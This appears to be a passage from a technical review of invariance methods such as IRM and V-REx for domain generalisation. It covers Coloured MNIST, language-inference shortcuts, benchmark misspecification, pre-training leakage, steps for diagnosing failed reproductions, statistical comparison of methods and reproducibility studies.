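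With the copied outcome, ERM scored far below chance, as it does in the reversed environment of Coloured MNIST. IRM and V-REx raised the AUC by only 0.04, whereas a model that ignored the copy would have scored about 0.88. Selecting models on a separate environment in which the copy was wrong half the time raised ERM's AUC by 0.37. IRM then scored about 0.055 higher than ERM, and V-REx scored lower than ERM. The spread between repetitions was large, at 0.09 for ERM and 0.14 for V-REx, so the order of the methods is uncertain. But the choice of validation data clearly mattered more than the choice of penalty.

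Zhang and colleagues also made the patient's weight at admission a spurious feature by adding noise that depended on whether the patient died. When the strength of this link varied more between training regions, test scores rose, which they attribute to the methods detecting the spurious feature more easily. However, ERM, which makes no use of the differences between regions, gained as much as IRM (in one comparison both rose from about 0.39 to 0.56). A simpler explanation is that a feature whose link to the outcome varies more is also less useful in the pooled data.

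The experiment with the patient's sex may be an unsuitable test of IRM and V-REx, although it seems like the strongest evidence against the methods. A spurious relation reverses, the network has no photographic pre-training to help it, and IRM and V-REx didn't outperform ERM even with selection on an intermediate environment. But removing patients by sex and outcome also changed the overall death rate, which the published shares put at about 32%, 45% and 38% in the three training regions and 17% in the test region. The regions therefore differ in the right level of confidence for a given set of symptoms, which IRM assumes is constant, and in the difficulty of the task, which V-REx assumes is constant.

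### Language inference

IRM has had somewhat more success with text. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, NeurIPS 2021) tested it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often learn shortcuts for this task. For example, a second sentence that contains "not" is more often a contradiction, so a model can guess the label from the second sentence alone.

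Dranker et al. began with an artificial task modelled on Coloured MNIST. ERM scored 0% at test and IRM scored 100%, which was possible because the test labels had no noise. They then took real sentence pairs and added a marker before the second sentence. The marker matched the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The network was BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text.

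| Training | Marker right 80% of the time | Marker right 33% | Marker always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker in training | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost when the marker was always wrong. This was a gain of only 4 points, because ERM lost less accuracy than it did on Coloured MNIST. BERT could find the right answer from the sentences about 90% of the time, while the marker was right only 80% of the time on average, so a model trained with ERM could do better by using the sentences than by relying on the marker alone. Many real tasks also have cleaner labels than the original Coloured MNIST, and are closer to ColoredMNIST-01 in this respect.

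The last experiments used shortcuts that already existed in the data. To create environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the shortcut alone, sorted sentence pairs by whether that model predicted the right label, and mixed the two groups in different proportions. IRM scored 65.1% and ERM 62.6% on pairs where the second sentence was misleading, but IRM scored 91.4% and ERM 97.4% where it pointed to the right label. IRM would therefore be more accurate overall only if at least about 71% of the pairs with such a clue were misleading.

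When the shortcut was instead the number of words the two sentences share, IRM gained 1.5 points on misleading pairs, well within the variation between runs. Dranker and colleagues note that the misleading pairs in the first test are also harder for people, since human annotators disagreed about them more often. Some of the remaining errors on those pairs may therefore be unrelated to the shortcut.

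Neither gain carried over to test sets that other researchers had built. IRM did worse than ERM on HANS, a set designed so that shortcuts based on shared words fail, and matched ERM on a set with rewritten first sentences. IRM's advantage also depended on a large training set and a strong shortcut that affected most examples. With less data, some runs collapsed, as on Coloured MNIST, but this was easy to notice because training accuracy was also near chance.

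### Do the test sets contain the problem?

An invariance penalty can improve test accuracy only if relying on the spurious feature reduces that accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in 2020 that Coloured MNIST differs from the other DomainBed datasets in this respect. Its environments change the relation between image and label, while those in the other datasets change only what the images look like. For example, a sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but being a sketch doesn't make an image more likely to show a horse.

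Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) generalise this observation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. Put simply, the conditions require a model that uses every correlation in the training data to do worse in the test environment than one that uses only the stable correlations. If the first model does as well or better, they call the benchmark misspecified for this purpose.

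Coloured MNIST shows what the condition requires. Take again a network that reads digits perfectly and follows colour in some of the cases where colour and shape disagree. If colour is right 85% of the time in training and a share $c$ of the time at test, then each point of training accuracy gained by using more colour changes test accuracy by

$$\frac{c-0.75}{0.85-0.75}\ \text{points}.$$

For the reversed environment, $c=0.10$, which gives the 6.5-point drop already seen under DomainBed's validation rule. If colour were right 80% of the time at test, there would instead be a 0.5-point gain. Models that used more colour would still score higher in both the training and test environments, even though colour had become less reliable, and a penalty that removed colour would lower test accuracy by 5 points. Removing a spurious correlation therefore improves test accuracy only if the correlation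 weakens so much that the stable feature becomes the better predictor.

In the second case, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that this pattern disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows it can't be a good test of reliance on spurious features. They found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, and that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites.

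Even if most real datasets show accuracy on the line and harmful reversals are rare, ERM may not be good enough, because the exceptions can be serious. Salaudeen and Koyejo make this point in their interview with Stanford HAI, using X-rays of collapsed lungs as an example. Many of these X-rays show a chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on such images but misses patients who have not yet been treated.

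A test set may also contain reversals that are too rare to show up in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy on the line can result from pooling very different test examples, and they offer a method, OODSelect, for finding coherent groups among them. If 95% of the Coloured MNIST test images had the training colours and 5% had the reversed ones, the colour-only model would be right 81% of the time. It would beat the shape-only model by 6 points overall while getting 90% of the reversed images wrong. Researchers can detect such a failure by scoring the affected group separately, without a new dataset.

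Some researchers have looked for image datasets with a more suitable spurious feature. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* introduced a test based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the network has to recognise a smile and hair colour is the spurious feature. The paper also tested on PACS and VLCS, treating texture and background as the spurious features. It proposes BLOC-IRM, a variant of IRM Games that makes the separate classifiers for each environment converge to one, and reports that it beat seven earlier invariance methods in nearly all settings. The PACS result is hard to interpret as success against a spurious feature, because texture in PACS mostly identifies the style of a picture and not the object in it.

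### What pre-trained weights contribute

Another weakness of the photographic benchmarks is that ImageNet contains photographs of many of the same kinds of object, so a network pre-trained on it may already have learned what the test is supposed to measure. To check this, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared a ResNet-50 trained in full on the training environments with one that kept its ImageNet features fixed and trained only the last layer, and so learned much less from those environments. They also measured how much each test environment differs from ImageNet, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is smaller for more similar sets of images.

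| Test environment | FID from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

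Training the whole network lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on the three environments most similar to ImageNet. An invariance penalty acts on what the network learns from the training environments, and in these three cases the network would have done better by learning less from them. But on sketches, training the whole network raised accuracy by 31 points, so pre-training can't fully explain why IRM and V-REx fail to beat ERM on PACS.

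Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of the fixed features to leakage of test information. They recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised pre-training, which uses images without their labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, training the whole network on Office-Home was again better than training only the last layer (57.3% vs. 43.4%). They take this as a sign of less leakage, but it may just mean that self-supervised features are harder to use without further training. With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, training only the last layer reached just 11.8%.

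Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model in several environments, because settings tuned to one test environment are less likely to suit several. On one part of NICO++, a dataset of objects against different backgrounds, choosing settings with test labels raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test environment and by 0.72 points with three. When they re-evaluated ten methods under their revised rules, the ranking changed.

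Larger pre-training sets make the problem worse. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, from 2025, notes that web image collections cover so many styles that they may include the test environments. It therefore uses two training sets, one of natural images and one of renditions such as drawings, each chosen to exclude the style of its corresponding test images. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, also from 2025, examines whether newer methods are better or only start from better weights. It reports that similarity between test images and pre-training data explains less than earlier studies suggested.

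Pre-training does little to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature when that feature predicts the training labels better than the intended one. In *GRIT*, ERM on frozen CLIP features scored 17.0% because the classifier still relied on colour, although CLIP had surely learned to represent digit shapes.

### Benchmarks in 2026

Researchers are still extending comparisons under equal conditions to new kinds of data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduces MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for tasks that combine several types of input. It compares nine methods on six datasets with the same networks, data splits, settings and selection rules, and also tests what happens when an input is corrupted or missing. It interprets DomainBed as showing that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. This is a stronger claim than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz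 made in the DomainBed paper, where they wrote that their result does not refute earlier work, because competing methods might also improve with a better implementation.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) attributes the difference between benchmarks to the kind of spurious feature they contain. Colour in Coloured MNIST and hair colour in CelebA are simple features whose relation to the label changes strongly, and the paper's theory predicts that methods that compare environments or groups can remove them. The changes in DomainBed's photographs are subtler and involve many features at once, which weakens the conditions the theory needs.

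In the paper's own Coloured MNIST experiment, IRM scored only slightly higher than ERM, even though colour is a simple feature. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0%, ERM 69.0% and the greyscale baseline 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%. ERM was then within 3 points of the greyscale baseline, so no penalty could have gained much more than that by removing colour. These scores are not comparable with the original 66.9%, because the greyscale baseline could not have reached 93% if a quarter of the test labels were wrong.

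## How can a failed reproduction be diagnosed?

A low score on Coloured MNIST can come from wrong data, a coding error, unsuitable settings or an objective that favours the wrong predictor. Starting with checks that need no training and leaving repeated searches until last saves time. Test accuracy alone rarely identifies the cause, but combining it with training accuracy and the size of the penalty usually leaves only one or two explanations.

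### Seven checks, cheapest first

1. Measure how often colour and digit shape match the final label. Colour should match in 80% and 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images, and shape in 75% everywhere. With 25,000 images, chance typically moves these figures by less than 0.3 points. If a program colours the images before it adds the label noise, colour matches in 65%, 70% and 30% instead. This check rules out a changed task, though finding digits shared between environments also requires comparing their index numbers.

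2. Train ERM and the greyscale baseline. ERM should reach about 85% in training and 10 to 17% at test, and the greyscale baseline about 73% on both. If the greyscale network can't learn, the fault lies in the network, the optimiser or the image loading, and no change to the penalty will help.

3. Run the official code unchanged. If IRM averages about 66% at test, the hardware and software versions are fine, and there is a working program to compare with the new one. Then give both programs the same outputs and labels. Ten images with one colour disagreement and ten with two are enough to recreate the colour-only predictor from the worked example. At 85% confidence, its IRMv1 penalty is 0.0075 in each environment, and its V-REx variance is also 0.0075. A V-REx function that divides by $m-1$ returns 0.015, and one that squares the difference between the losses returns 0.030.

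4. Record the loss and the penalty separately for each environment. This rules out a term that has no effect, which the total loss can hide. In an audit of a feature-scaling method, Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, found one loss term at exactly zero in the logs of every main run. The program had requested a gradient with respect to a copy of a parameter that played no part in the loss. It got no gradient back and recorded zero.

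5. Vary the warm-up and the penalty weight together, including a weight of zero. This separates poor settings from deeper faults. If every combination behaves like ERM, the penalty probably isn't reaching the network's weights. If every nonzero weight causes collapse, the likely causes are the warm-up, the learning rate or the scaling of the loss. If even the official code fails throughout on a changed task, it is time to calculate whether the intended predictor still minimises the objective. Looking at test accuracy does no harm here, provided nobody reports the best combination as the method's result.

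6. Test the trained network at several colour rates. This rules out a good score that depends on one particular test environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* plots accuracy and loss against the colour rate for several V-REx penalty weights, and the lines become flatter as the weight rises. A weight of 100 gave the lowest loss in the worse training environment, so worst-case training would have preferred it, even though larger weights made the network less dependent on colour.

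7. Repeat the entire search, with new random settings, data splits and starting weights. Ten seeds at fixed settings show how much training varies, but not how often the search finds good settings. If 5% of random settings work, a search with 20 draws includes at least one of them 64% of the time. Three teams that follow the same protocol would all have one only 26% of the time, so they could disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

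### What the numbers usually mean

The table applies to the standard task only. The losses are approximate and assume log loss.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Losses at 10% and 20% colour disagreement | Penalty | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 85% | 10–17% | 0.34 and 0.51 for colour alone | Clearly above zero | Reliance on colour |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 and 0.69 | Zero | Collapse |
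| Lower than at test | Often above 70% | Slightly higher at 10% | Small | Inverted colour rule |
| Near 100% | Usually far below 50% | Near zero | Tiny | Memorisation |
| About 70% | About 70% | Both about 0.6 | Small | The method worked |

Some results fall between these rows. A network with 65% accuracy in training and 50% at test has not collapsed, because a constant predictor would score 50% on both. Counting the images assigned to each class confirms whether a network has collapsed. Training accuracy between 85% and 100% usually means the network relies on colour and has memorised some images. These two faults often occur together, because the penalty has little effect once the network has memorised images.

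An inverted colour rule can be detected without test labels. A network that predicts against the colour is slightly less accurate in the training environment where colour is more reliable, whereas an ERM network is more accurate there. For the Fishr network that scored 73.8% at test, the calculated difference in accuracy between the two environments is only about 1.1 points. Splitting held-back training images by whether colour agrees with the label makes the effect much easier to see, because the gap between those two groups is about 11 points.

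### An invented case with two faults

In a hypothetical case, a student implements IRMv1 from the formula, copies the 2019 settings but trains in batches of 1,024 images, and gets 85% accuracy in training and 12% at test. The network evidently relies on colour, but the cause could be wrong data, a weak penalty or a penalty that has no effect.

The colour rates are correct. ERM scores 85% and 12%. The greyscale baseline scores 72%, so the network can learn shape. The official code reaches 66% on the same computer. The student's penalty function returns the right value for the twenty test images, which rules out an error in the formula.

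The decisive clue is in the log, where the penalty stays near 0.007 after the warm-up. Multiplied by its weight of 91,257, the penalty adds about 640 to an objective in which the ordinary loss is below 1, so an optimiser working on this objective would reduce the penalty at once. The student finds that the program calculates the penalty correctly but discards the information needed to differentiate it, so the penalty has no effect on the network's weights. PyTorch, the library used for the official code, keeps that information only if the programmer asks for it.

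After the correction, accuracy is 50% in every environment and the network puts all images in one class. The correction was right, but it exposed a second fault. The student had kept the warm-up at 190 steps, which is less than four passes through the data at this batch size. This had not caused collapse before because the penalty had no influence. With full batches, ten runs average 68% accuracy in training and 65% at test.

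### Is the fault in the features or the classifier?

A network that follows colour may have failed to learn shape, or it may have learned shape without using it. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, distinguish these cases by keeping a trained network's features fixed and fitting new final layers to them. They divide the test error into four parts:

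- Training underfitting is the network's error in the training environments.
- Test inseparability is the change in error from there to the test environments when a new final layer is fitted to the test environments alone. A high value means that the features don't separate the classes there.
- Training-test misalignment is the further test error that appears when one new final layer has to serve the training and test environments together.
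- Classifier non-invariance is the further test error of the final layer that the original training produced. A high value means that a better classifier was available on the same features.

Applying these definitions to standard Coloured MNIST gives the following values for ideal networks, in percentage points:

| Network | Training underfitting | Test inseparability | Misalignment | Classifier non-invariance | Test error |
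|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Features hold only colour | 15 | −5 | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| Features hold colour and shape, classifier follows colour | 15 | −5 | 15 | 65 | 90 |
| Features hold only shape | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The two networks that predict from colour have the same training and test errors, but they need different repairs. If the features encode only colour, no new classifier will work in all three environments, and the network has to learn shape first. If they also encode shape, replacing the final layer can reduce the test error from 90% to 25%. The features of ERM networks probably encode both, since the ERM network that Ramé and colleagues trained scored 71.0% on digits without colour. The −5 arises because a layer fitted to the reversed environment can predict the opposite of colour and be right 90% of the time.

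Galstyan and colleagues used a different version of Coloured MNIST, with five environments, 50 colour channels and a separate set of digit colours in each environment. Most methods had an error above 80% in unseen environments. The features they learned still separated the digits within each environment, so the error came from misalignment, the classifier or both. The exception was a penalty based on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, which discouraged features that reveal the environment. At a penalty weight near 1, the error was 9% in both training and unseen environments, and stronger penalties made the features collapse. At a weight of 0.1, the total error stayed above 70% throughout training while its main source shifted from underfitting to the other three parts, a change that could not be detected from the total alone.

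On Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from five hospitals, inseparability accounted for the largest part of the better methods' error. Galstyan and colleagues then tried fixed features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. ERM's test error fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and IRM reached 8.1% on the same features. This is weak evidence that fixing the features reduced the error, because the researchers also changed the network's architecture and replaced random starting weights with pre-trained ones.

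The method needs labels from the unseen environments, so it can explain a failure but can't fairly select a model. Its estimates are also imperfect, so small differences between the four parts mean little. On the validation hospital, for example, one ERM run had an error of 9.7%, below the estimated minimum of 12.3% for those features.

### How sure can one be that two methods differ?

Even after the code works, it is often unclear whether a gap of one or two points is real. Gupta and Sethi's October 2026 evaluation is a good model for checking this. The method they tested rescales a network's features by a learned number for each training environment. They compared six training conditions on four datasets, with four test environments per dataset and four seeds, and all 384 runs finished. They chose checkpoints using only the training environments, and reran ERM instead of copying published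 scores.

One condition was a matched control. It used the new method's training procedure, but with fixed scales and every extra loss term switched off. The table gives accuracy for the three most informative conditions:

| Condition | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.88% | 77.19% | 70.21% | 47.13% | 70.10% |
| Matched control | 84.22% | 75.38% | 70.05% | 44.14% | 68.45% |
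| Full method | 84.87% | 76.42% | 68.52% | 44.17% | 68.50% |

The full method scores below ERM on every dataset, by 1.61 points on average. But the matched control scores below ERM by almost the same amount, so the deficit may come mainly from the training procedure rather than the learned scales. That procedure clips large gradients and passes images through the network six times per update, compared with once for ERM, and the extra passes alter the running averages that the network uses to normalise its features. The comparison is rough, because the full method scored 1.0 point higher than the control on VLCS but 1.5 points lower on Office-Home.

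For their main test, Gupta and Sethi averaged over seeds and test environments and treated each dataset as one observation. They had 64 matched pairs of ERM and full-method runs, but runs on the same dataset are not independent, so treating each pair as a separate observation would exaggerate the certainty. With four datasets, the differences between the methods can have 16 possible patterns of plus and minus signs. If neither method tended to do better, all 16 would be equally likely, and only two have the same sign for every dataset. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125. Gupta and Sethi corrected for having two main comparisons, which raised it to 0.25.

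The result was not significant even before the correction, because four datasets are too few for this test to reach significance. Seven datasets that all favoured ERM would have been enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 after the correction. A conventional 95% interval, which assumes roughly normal differences, runs from 3.17 to 0.04 points below ERM and just excludes zero. Gupta and Sethi had declared the stricter test primary, and they claim no difference.

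They don't claim that the methods are equal either, since that needs a separate test. They ran an equivalence test for another comparison, between a separate learned scale for each environment and one shared scale. The average difference was 0.13 points, with a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.17, well inside a margin of one point either way. They disclose that they chose this margin after seeing their earlier results but before the added runs finished. The equivalence held only for the selected checkpoints. At the last training step, the interval was wider and extended beyond the margin.

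### What formal reproduction studies found

In a report for a 2020 reproducibility challenge, Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran ReBias, a method that trains a network to be statistically independent of a deliberately biased one. The biased network has small filters, so it relies on local cues such as colour and texture. On biased MNIST, where each digit has a usual background colour, the authors' code gave results within 1% of the published ones, averaged over three runs. The gap between ReBias and ordinary training shrank as colour became less reliable, so Chakraborty and Das added four training sets in which colour matched the digit 98%, 95%, 90% and 85% of the time. The table shows accuracy on test images whose colour reveals nothing about the digit, for the four published settings and one of the added ones:

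| Colour matches digit in training | Ordinary training | ReBias |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 95.0% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

The published numbers were reproducible, but ReBias's advantage over ordinary training disappeared once 1% of the training images had an unusual colour. This was already visible at the last published setting, and ordinary training stayed slightly ahead at all four added settings.

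The ImageNet part of the study failed. Chakraborty and Das didn't have enough graphics memory for the original batches of 128 images, so they used batches of 16, and ReBias's gradients exploded after the first epoch. Adding up the gradients from eight small batches didn't help. The original authors confirmed that HSIC, which ReBias also uses, needs large batches. HSIC compares the images within a batch with one another, so eight batches of 16 provide only 960 pairs, compared with 8,128 in one batch of 128.

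However, batch size may not be the whole explanation. The biased network, trained without HSIC, scored 79.9% on the validation images but 0% when accuracy was averaged over groups of similar texture. If both scores come from the same images and the same checkpoint, they cannot both be correct, so the evaluation code should also have been checked.

*[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95.1% on a ten-digit coloured MNIST. The original method generates a digit's shape, texture and background separately and combines them at random, so that a classifier trained on the images learns to ignore colour. With the original pre-trained generator, accuracy was 92.7% without real images in the training set and 97.0% with them. When the team retrained the generator from the supplied settings, the scores were 43.9% and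 69.0%. The classifier code evidently worked, and the fault lay in the generator's training or its settings. The team could narrow the fault down this far only because the original authors had shared the trained generator.

Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, traced the failure to the generator, where the masks that define the digits' shapes often collapsed into a black disc with a white border. Changing the settings didn't help, partly because their names in the configuration files didn't match those in the original paper. Adding a loss term that penalised mask pixels near the edge of the image raised the average accuracy to 89.8%. For the ImageNet version, training with the default settings would have taken more than 200 hours, compared with the 12 claimed in the original paper. A different configuration file in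 the same repository reduced this to about 20 hours.

The paper and its code also differed on whether the classifier's training set should include the original images. On a version of MNIST with textured backgrounds, Bagad and colleagues found that including them lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 62.8%, while Ankit and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 88.4%. Bagad and colleagues ran most experiments only once and call their results indicative, so chance may explain part of this contradiction. Both teams largely confirmed the MNIST result with the pre-trained generator, but had to replace the full ImageNet with a much smaller dataset.

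*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a broader study by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), suggests how common such problems are. The team selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the authors. They reproduced six fully and five partly. Six attempts failed, and five produced no result, mostly because time ran out or the paper gave too little detail.

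Reproductions at least partly succeeded for six of the seven papers with both code and data available, but for five of the 15 with only data available. With so few papers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The criterion was also generous, because one matching experiment was enough for a partial success.

Problems with data were the clearest warning sign. In five papers the dataset found online didn't match the one described, and in four the division into training, validation and test data was missing. None of these papers was reproducible, so the data is worth checking first. By contrast, all four papers with unspecified random seeds were at least partly reproducible, as were four of the six that left out hyperparameters. Hyperparameters matter more for IRM on Coloured MNIST, where the wrong warm-up or penalty weight can reduce accuracy from 66% to 50% or 15%.
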